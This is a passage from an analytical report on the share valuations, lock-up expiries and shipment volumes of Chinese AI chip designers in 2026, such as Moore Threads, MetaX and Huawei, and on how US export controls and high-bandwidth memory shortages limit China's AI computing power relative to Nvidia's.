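Cambricon has a higher ratio than Moore Threads, but it keeps 39% of its revenue as profit. Its shares trade at about 150 times its profit for the latest twelve months. Moore Threads still made a loss over the same period, so it has no price-to-earnings figure.

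Nvidia first reached a market value of $5 trillion in October 2025. That was about 27 times its revenue for the previous year, close to Moore Threads' 32, but Nvidia kept more than half of that revenue as profit. Nvidia's sales have since doubled. If investors valued it at the same multiple of latest-quarter sales as Moore Threads, it would be worth about $9.6 trillion.

### What would Moore Threads have to earn in 2030?

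Suppose an investor buys Moore Threads at 272.57 yuan and wants a return of 12% a year, a modest demand for such a risky share. The company pays no dividends before the end of 2030 and issues no new shares. By then it has matured, and investors pay 30 times its annual profit. The market value it needs is:

128 × 1.12⁴ = 202 billion yuan

At 30 times profit, that requires a profit of 6.7 billion yuan. If the company keeps 25% of its revenue as profit, it needs revenue of 26.9 billion. Other assumptions give very different answers:

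| Revenue needed in 2030, billion yuan | 15% profit margin | 25% profit margin | 40% profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors pay 20 times profit | 67 | 40 | 25 |
| Investors pay 30 times profit | 45 | 27 | 17 |
| Investors pay 40 times profit | 34 | 20 | 13 |

The margin in the right-hand column is close to Cambricon's current one. The middle column is plausible for Moore Threads if it can hold its gross margin at the 54% it earned in the first nine months of 2026. After spending 24% of its revenue on research, sales and administration and paying tax at 15%, it would keep about 25%. But if the gross margin fell to 45%, the same spending would leave only 18%, and the company would need revenue of about 37 billion yuan.

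To reach revenue of 27 billion yuan, Moore Threads would have to grow about 51% a year for four years from the 5.2 billion that the brokerage Guotai Haitong expects for 2026. Few companies grow that fast for that long. Moore Threads has recently grown much faster, though from a very small base.

Guotai Haitong is far more optimistic. It expects revenue of 30 billion yuan and a profit of 9.1 billion as early as 2028, 凤凰网 reports. The brokerage's target price of 663.03 yuan is 100 times the profit per share it forecasts for 2027. The target is therefore very sensitive to the forecast, in which profit rises sixteenfold in a single year.

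The company would also have to get the chips made. IDC counted 56,000 Moore Threads accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026. The company's revenue in that period was 1.74 billion yuan, or about 31,000 yuan per card. At that rate, 27 billion yuan of annual revenue would require selling about 870,000 cards a year. Selling more expensive chips would reduce that number, but they would probably need more high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce.

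Under the same assumptions, the first-day closing price would have required revenue of 66 billion yuan in 2030. The revenue required at the December 2026 price is much lower, though still demanding.

### Why shares fell when the first lock-up ended

Before 7 September, investors could trade only about 30.2 million of Moore Threads' shares (its free float), according to Yicai. These were worth 15.7 billion yuan at the previous close of about 519 yuan, yet their price set the value of the whole company at 244 billion yuan.

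With so few shares available, a small group of enthusiasts can hold all of them. Investors who think the price is absurdly high have little influence on it, because mainland China tightly restricts short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). Most of the investors who had paid 114.28 yuan in the IPO, and so had the most reason to sell, were in a lock-up period and could not.

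On 7 September, 25.8 million more shares became tradable, raising the free float to 56 million. If investors had wanted to hold the same 15.7 billion yuan of shares as before, the price would have had to fall to:

15.7 billion ÷ 56 million = 280 yuan

That would be a fall of 46%. The shares actually fell 20% that day, the most the rules allow, and 31% over the week. Some institutions presumably kept their shares, and the lower price attracted new buyers. One investor in private companies, quoted the day after Moore Threads' shares fell, said institutions with IPO shares would certainly sell if they could, whatever the company's results, because they were still making so much money.

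Investors had known since the IPO when the lock-up would end, so the share price should have adjusted earlier. It may not have done so because the locked-up owners couldn't sell and sceptics had few ways to bet against the shares.

MetaX's first lock-up ended ten days later and increased its free float by 75%, but its shares rose by as much as 5% that morning. 郑 points out that they had already fallen by a third between 1 and 14 September. Holders who were already free to sell seem to have sold before the lock-up ended, after seeing what had happened to Moore Threads.

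### The larger unlock in December

By 4 December, Moore Threads' tradable shares were worth 15.3 billion yuan, almost the same as before the September unlock. The simple calculation above therefore looks very accurate for that unlock, but several other things had also pushed the price down, and the calculation failed completely at the next unlock.

On 7 December another 185.9 million shares became tradable, nearly 40% of the company. This raised the free float more than fourfold, to 242 million. By the same reasoning, the price should have fallen to 63 yuan. Instead the shares dropped to a record low of 249.23 in early trading but closed at 285.05, up 4.6%, Yicai reports. Investors traded 9.9 billion yuan of the shares, more than on any earlier day.

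The difference is probably due to who owned the shares. In September they belonged to funds that had bought in the IPO for a quick profit. In December most belonged to early backers, many of them state-owned. Before the unlock, a China Mobile fund said it had no plans to sell its shares in Moore Threads, and several other state investors said they would keep holding. Such statements don't bind them for long. The earliest outside investor, Peixian Qianyao, paid about 1.9 million yuan for a holding now worth more than 4.6 billion, so it has a strong incentive to sell at almost any price.

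Moore Threads also tried to reassure the market. In November it said it would spend 500 million to 1 billion yuan buying back its own shares, at up to 511 yuan each. That would cover at most 2% of the shares released in December. Just before the unlock, it said that customers had installed 20,000 of its S5000 cards in a single cluster, its largest delivery so far, but cautioned that further orders were uncertain.

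Another 10.9 million MetaX shares will be unlocked for trading on 17 December, and Biren's founder and main early investors will be allowed to sell from January. Enflame had only 17.9 million tradable shares in November, which may help explain its high share price.

### October: better results, lower prices

Cambricon and Hygon both reported strong growth in late October, but by 27 October their shares had fallen more than 40% from their highs around July. Ge attributes the fall to worries that investment in AI infrastructure might not pay off. The whole mainland market was also falling that month.

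Good results can't support a share price if investors already expected even better ones. In the calculation for Moore Threads, nearly all the value comes from profits in 2030 and later. If investors come to expect that the shares will trade at only 20 times profit by then, the price should fall by a third at once, even if sales double next quarter.

Biren also sold 153 million new shares at HK$46.20 in July and another 130 million at HK$31.08 in October. The two sales together raised twice as much as its IPO, but each existing share now represents a smaller part of the business. Biren closed at HK$20.10 on 30 October, so buyers in the second sale had lost 35% in less than three weeks.

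### November: a rally, then record lows

On the morning of 12 November, shares in Moore Threads rose 9.7%, MetaX 10.7%, Biren 11% and Enflame 16.8%. JRJ lists several causes, few of which changed what these companies could produce. They include Alibaba's application to list T-Head, rising rents for computing power and gains in foreign chip shares. JRJ gives most weight to reports that Nvidia's board was preparing to remove Jensen Huang, which might lead Chinese cloud companies to rely less on Nvidia.

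The US rule of 16 November affected production by closing the remaining routes to foreign foundries. It should also have increased demand for domestic chips by making it harder to rent Nvidia's chips abroad. Investors at first seemed more worried about supply. On the afternoon of 25 November, Biren was down 18.7% at HK$14.08 and Iluvatar CoreX 17.5%, according to 东方财富网's *港股国产GPU股跌幅扩大 壁仞科技和天数智芯双双跌近18%* (2026). Yicai reports that both companies and MetaX reached their lowest prices since listing that day. The steepest falls came more than a week after the rule was published, so other news may have contributed.

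Shares in companies further up the supply chain rose sharply. On 30 November the packaging company SJ Semiconductor, the packaging materials supplier HHCK and the lithography equipment maker Circuit Fabology rose by the 20% limit. Huafeng, which makes connectors for Huawei's Ascend systems, hit the limit for the second time. Zhao Xi, investment director at the Shanghai firm Yinghao Asset Management, told Yicai Global that the US restrictions strengthened the case for domestic alternatives. Zhao also cited market expectations that Huawei's monthly output of its newest chips could rise from tens of thousands to more than 100,000.

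This makes sense if manufacturing is scarcer than chip designs. When many designers need the same packaging lines, the owner of those lines can raise prices. Suppliers also gain whether Huawei or a smaller company wins the customer. Biren or MetaX, however, could lose both factory capacity and sales if Huawei produces more.

### Are the prices a bubble?

Share prices form a bubble when investors buy mainly because they expect to sell to someone else for more. Investors valued Enflame at about 18.2 billion yuan in its last private share sale of 2025, according to 财新网's *AI芯片公司燧原上市开盘涨188% 市值约1700亿元* (2026). By midday on its debut in September 2026, its market value was 169.5 billion yuan, more than nine times as much. Its revenue had grown fast, but by far less than that. The pattern goes beyond AI chips. 中金在线's *燧原科技今日登陆科创板 发行价142.18元 中一签能赚多少？* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the companies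 that listed on the mainland in 2026 had reached their highest price on their first day.

Comparing chip companies with one another can hide a bubble. Enflame said in its listing notice that its offer price, at 61.8 times 2025 sales, was below the average for similar companies. The comparison offers little reassurance if those companies are overpriced too.

Some specialists were sceptical. In July Luo Shangpei, a director at Galaxy Securities in Hong Kong, said Iluvatar CoreX's shares were not cheap and the company would probably have to raise money several more times. It had just sold new shares at HK$476 each, equivalent to HK$159 after a later bonus issue, according to 钛媒体's *天数智芯：完成根据一般授权配售新H股* (2026). By 25 November the buyers had lost about three-quarters of their money.

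A private-equity investor quoted anonymously in September thought the chips themselves were overpriced. The investor said they cost about 100,000 yuan each in 2026 and would be very poor value at 200,000 to 300,000 yuan if they only matched Nvidia's H200. That judgment depends on the price of an H200, which was even higher in China in October. If Nvidia could sell freely there again, the domestic chips would be a bad purchase.

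Soon after listing, Moore Threads warned that its shares had risen a lot in a short time, that it was still losing money and that its new products had yet to bring in meaningful income. MetaX warned in its report for the first half of 2026 that revenue might grow more slowly than expected and that losses might continue. Companies must disclose such risks, so these warnings don't prove that managers thought the shares were too expensive.

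Supporters of the high prices argue that export controls give domestic designers a large market with little foreign competition. Orient Securities expects leading model developers to adopt domestic chips faster. Zheshang Securities forecasts that sales of domestic general-purpose GPUs in China will reach 222 billion yuan in 2029. Moore Threads would need only about 12% of that market to earn the 27 billion yuan calculated above. Yu Jia, who heads research on Chinese technology companies at UBS Securities, also expects rapid growth through 2027, citing rising investment by Chinese cloud companies.

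Brokerages earn money when investors trade, and their forecasts tend to be optimistic. But the demand is real, and companies such as Cambricon already make large profits from it. The argument is weaker in assuming that scarcity will benefit the chip designers. Yu warns that factory yields, high-bandwidth memory and circuit boards could limit shipments. Moore Threads' gross margin fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2026 to 49% in the second, partly because memory became more expensive. If the company had benefited most from the shortage, its margin should have risen, as Cambricon's did.

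A protected market also can't explain why investors pay so much more in Shanghai than in Hong Kong. Moore Threads, listed in Shanghai, and Biren, listed in Hong Kong, sell similar products to the same market, but Moore Threads' price-to-sales ratio is twice as high. Moore Threads' recent profits may justify some of the difference. But Shanghai-listed Enflame's ratio is almost six times Biren's, even though Enflame is losing money and depends on Tencent for most of its sales. Moore Threads' planned Hong Kong listing would allow a better comparison, because the same company's shares would then trade in both cities.

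## How much of China's AI computing can domestic chips supply?

Chinese designers supplied 41% of the AI cards shipped in China in 2025 and probably about 60% in the first half of 2026. But they meet a much smaller share of the country's demand, perhaps 20% to 30% by value. Huawei supplies about half of the domestic cards and most of the domestic computing power. In 2026, Chinese designers together will probably produce 5% to 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

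### Cards shipped

The most detailed counts come from IDC. Its 2025 figures appear in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* and The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, and most of its 2026 figures appear in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). A dash marks a missing figure, and some card numbers are calculated from IDC's percentages.

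| Supplier | Cards, 2025 | Share | Cards, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 7% | About 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | About 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 3% | About 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | About 83,000 | 2% | About 60,000 | 3% |
| MetaX | About 66,000 | 2% | – | – |
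| Iluvatar CoreX | About 50,000 | 1% | – | – |
| Moore Threads | – | – | 56,000 | 3% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% | – | – |
| All suppliers | About 4 million | 100% | 2.008 million | 100% |

Nvidia's 34% share leaves 66% for AMD and the Chinese designers. If AMD kept its 4%, the domestic share was about 62%. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) had already put the domestic share above half in July.

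The total for the first half of 2026, from AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), is almost exactly half the 2025 total. Domestic cards therefore mostly replaced Nvidia's rather than adding to the number of cards in China.

Huawei's growth also looks slower when compared with the previous half-year. Its latest half-year shipments were more than 80% higher than in the first half of 2025, when it shipped just over 300,000 cards, but only about 13% higher than in the second half, when it must have shipped about 500,000.

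The six suppliers that TechNode names had 81% of the market in the first half of 2026. If AMD had another 4%, at most 15% was left for the five newly listed companies. Four of the five make GPUs, the part of the market where Nvidia is strongest. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), shipments of non-GPU accelerators reached 1.016 million, overtaking GPU shipments. That leaves about 990,000 GPUs, and Nvidia supplied 68% of them.

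Forecasts for 2026 differ mainly in which chips they count. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators for cloud data centres, more than half of them from Huawei. TrendForce's forecast of 5 million high-end chips, which Zhang cites, probably includes foreign ones, because IDC's forecast of 19% growth implies a total market of about 4.8 million.

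### Computing power instead of cards

Counting cards treats all chips as equal, although Nvidia's B300 is 15 times as fast as its H20 at 16-bit arithmetic. Analysts often convert chips into "H100-equivalents" instead. For example, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which gives each chip a weight of 0.59. The weights below for other companies' chips come from the makers' specifications. T-Head's weight is the average for its two recent chips, one of which is three times as fast as the other.

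| First half of 2026 | Cards | Weight | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 572,000 | 0.59 | 337,000 |
| T-Head | 140,000 | 0.40 | 56,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 80,000 | 0.35 | 28,000 |
| Moore Threads | 56,000 | 0.51 | 28,000 |
| Total | 848,000 | 0.53 | 449,000 |

These four suppliers and Nvidia together shipped about 1.5 million cards, 56% of them from the four suppliers. Their share of the computing power depends on which chips Nvidia's 678,000 cards used. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC doesn't identify those chips or say whether the count includes Nvidia's most advanced ones.

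| If Nvidia's cards were | Nvidia's H100-equivalents | The four suppliers' share |
|---|---|---|
| All H20 | 102,000 | 82% |
| Half H20, half H200 | 390,000 | 54% |
| All H200 | 678,000 | 40% |
| All B300 | 1.54 million | 23% |

Counting cards therefore overstates the domestic share of computing power only if Nvidia's average card was more than about half as fast as an H200. It is unclear whether it was, because few licensed H200s had reached China by July.

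Peak speed also overstates Huawei's performance. Its Ascend 910C has about 79% of an H100's speed on paper, but McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed 60% as well. Reducing Huawei's weight to match would lower the 40% in the table to about 35%.

For generating text, where memory bandwidth matters most, the card count is more clearly misleading. The H20 has 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with about 3.2 for the 910C and 1.6 for the 950PR. Even if Nvidia had shipped only H20s, each would have had more bandwidth than the Huawei cards of the same period. (Nvidia's workstation cards have slower memory, so a large number of those would narrow the difference.)

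### How much computing do Chinese companies want?

Shares of shipments leave out customers who couldn't get chips. Zhang cites a report by Dadao Times Think Tank that puts the world market at 1.39 trillion yuan in the first half of 2026. Chinese companies supplied about 6% of it, while China accounted for an estimated 20% to 30% of demand. If Chinese customers bought all the domestic chips, those chips met between:

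6 ÷ 30 = 20% and 6 ÷ 20 = 30% of demand

Nvidia's recorded shipments can't have supplied the rest of the estimated demand, because each card would have had to cost about 290,000 to 490,000 yuan, far more than even an H200. The estimate must therefore include orders that nobody could fill, computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, or both.

Smuggled chips fill part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country.

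### Huawei's output and plans

Huawei, China's largest AI chip supplier, is not publicly traded. It expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The five newly listed companies had combined revenue of about 14 billion yuan, or $2.1 billion, over their latest twelve months. Huawei has orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, although all three also have access to other domestic designs.

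Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output from the memory available for each type of chip:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, possibly from CXMT | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 121,000 |
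| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

About 43% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 would depend on foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year, so Huawei needs much more domestic HBM in 2027 just to maintain its output of chips that can generate text quickly. The estimate of smuggled memory is especially uncertain because it relies on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue.

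Huawei is bringing forward the launch of its next chips. It plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) puts the 960DT, the training version, three quarters ahead of the earlier schedule. Huawei says each generation will double the computing power of the last. If so, the 960DT would roughly match the H200's 8-bit speed about three years after Nvidia began shipping that chip.

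Large customers plan to use these chips. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, for running models. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still trained largely on Nvidia chips in September.

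Huawei can't meet demand. It recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce. The most optimistic market expectation Zhao Xi mentioned to Yicai Global is a capacity of several hundred thousand chips a month, or well over 2 million a year. The supply of Chinese HBM could not support that output in 2027 unless many of the chips used slower memory.

### What Huawei leaves for the listed companies

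Customers have good reasons to want a supplier besides Huawei. Huawei runs a cloud service that competes with those of Alibaba and Tencent, and a buyer with no alternative would have had to accept the 60% price rise. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026, so Huawei's growth has not yet pushed the others out of the market.

Memory may limit them more than Huawei's competition does. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all of XMC's, which is a tenth as much as CXMT's. That share is enough for 240,000 of the 950DT with 96 gigabytes each. All other designers together would have enough for:

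240,000 × 0.25 ÷ 0.85 = about 71,000 such chips

If each card has 144 gigabytes, as MetaX's C600 and Enflame's L600 do, the figure falls to 47,000. But Chinese designers other than Huawei, including these two, shipped more than 600,000 cards in six months, so most of those cards must have used foreign HBM or slower kinds of memory.

Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei should have more HBM by 2028. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will by then use more than three times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026, and that Huawei's share will fall to 65%. That would give the other chipmakers HBM from nearly five times as many wafers, before any improvement in yields. Processors are a smaller problem than HBM. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to reach 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and says Huawei needs at most 20,000 of them for Ascend.

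Having so many chip designers duplicates work. Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX spent 2.7 billion yuan on research in the first half of 2026. Each has to write its own compiler and libraries and adapt them to every popular new model. Buyers also can't easily combine cards from different designers to train one large model, so 200,000 cards of four types are less useful for that than 200,000 of one type.

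However, sharing scarce memory with smaller chip designers doesn't necessarily waste it. Moore Threads' S5000 does 12.5 trillion 8-bit operations a second for each gigabyte of memory, compared with 10.4 trillion for the 96-gigabyte 950DT. The 950DT's memory is faster, but the S5000 makes good use of its memory for training or reading long prompts.

Having several designers also protects China if one company's chip is flawed or its suppliers face new restrictions. But Cambricon, T-Head and Kunlunxin already provide much of this protection, and each shipped more cards than Moore Threads in the first half of 2026. China probably needs fewer than four makers of general-purpose GPUs for this purpose. If HBM stays scarce, the weakest may have to merge or specialise, although their IPO money lets them delay this.

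### China's output against Nvidia's

Estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 differed by a factor of four. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected several of them and added two scenarios after President Trump approved H200 sales that December.

| Estimate | Huawei's chips in 2025 | Huawei's chips in 2026 | Computing power in 2026 compared with Nvidia's |
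|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire | 200,000 (all of China) | – | – |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire | 200,000–300,000 | – | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | – | 240,000 | About 0.5% |

The low forecasts for 2025 were badly wrong. IDC counted 812,000 chips shipped that year, which matches McGuire's high case, and that case assumed twice the largest public estimate. SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to hold back production, but Huawei seems to have had more foreign memory and more TSMC-made processors than most forecasters assumed. Part of the gap may also be because IDC counts shipments, which can include chips made in earlier years.

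McGuire multiplies assumed numbers of chips by their total processing performance. Epoch AI works out how many chips the available memory allows and compares their 8-bit speeds. The two methods give similar percentages because Nvidia's output is so large that a few hundred thousand more Ascends hardly change the result.

The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, according to an estimate cited by the Hudson Institute. That is 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million expected for the United States. At 2.27 H100s per B300, Huawei's output would equal 140,000 to 360,000 H100s, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. The percentage may be lower partly because the American total includes chips from companies other than Nvidia.

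Adding the other Chinese designers raises the total only modestly. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power that Chinese designers produce, which would put China's total at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Huawei's share is only 65%, the total is about 1.4 million. That range is 5% to 6% of Nvidia's output of 23 million. Google's TPUs alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which bases the figure on shipments by their supplier, Broadcom.

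Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts this at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which is in the United States. The American site would therefore have nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as many as all Chinese chip designers will produce in 2026.

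China's output is growing more slowly than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips Huawei produces nearly doubles between 2025 and 2026, but their total computing power rises by less because a 950 does only about two-thirds as much arithmetic as a 910C. Globally, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Epoch AI also considered an optimistic scenario for 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese wafers going to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is at least half of Nvidia's 2026 output and might meet a large part of China's demand, but it is less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

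### Do US export controls speed up or slow down self-sufficiency?

Jensen Huang argues that the export controls gave the Chinese market to Nvidia's rivals. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) quotes an interview in which he said that Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors had become "giants". Nvidia would profit from looser controls, but IDC's figures and the Chinese designers' revenue support his account. The designers' sales fund their next generation of chips, and shortages of Nvidia chips push good engineers to improve Chinese software. Epoch AI, which supports few of Huang's other conclusions, accepts that Huawei's software could improve faster because Chinese laboratories have to use it.

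That process has begun, though Huawei's developer community is still small. Huawei reported 5,270 monthly active developers in September. Moore Threads claims more than 800,000, but it can't be counting the same thing.

Supporters of the controls reply that China has lost computing power even though it has gained chip companies. Before the controls, China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, while China's designers will produce 1.1 to 1.4 million. Even if the Nvidia cards IDC counted in the first half of the year were all H200s and the second half matched the first, they would add only 1.4 million. China's total would still be little more than half of the 4.6 million, even assuming that it would have had no domestic chips without the controls.

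This comparison is rough, because Nvidia can't meet all its demand and might have sold China a smaller share. But it suggests domestic designers have captured only part of the business Nvidia lost. Huang has valued the lost market at $50 billion, and Huawei expects less than a quarter of that in revenue from AI chips in 2026.

The computing power used to train leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, by McGuire's figures, so a country that is short of chips for three years may fall behind in AI even if its factories later catch up. McGuire also points out that DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint, and that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in data centres as Chinese ones. The shortage of chips explains some of the difference in investment, but American companies also have larger revenues to invest.

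Opponents can answer that the new competitors will outlast the shortage. Huawei is already exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. Forecasters have also underestimated the company before. McGuire wrote that Huawei would not have a chip faster than the H200 until the end of 2027, but Huawei has since moved that chip up to the first quarter.

China's own restrictions complicate both arguments. McGuire considered its refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, but Chinese officials still limited imports after the United States approved the H200. If about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, they have roughly half as much computing power as all the chips Chinese designers will produce in 2026. The government appears willing to accept a serious shortage to guarantee its designers a market. Looser US rules would therefore not automatically restore Nvidia's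 old market share, because China's import limits now provide part of the protection that Huang blames on US policy.

US limits on Nvidia's chips protect Chinese designers from competition, while US limits on high-bandwidth memory and manufacturing equipment stop them from making enough chips to take full advantage. Relaxing only the limits on Nvidia's chips in 2026 would probably have given Chinese companies much more computing power without reducing Huawei's output, since Huawei was already selling everything it could make. It would have been riskier for Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX, whose chips run adapted CUDA programs and whose customers could most easily go back to Nvidia.
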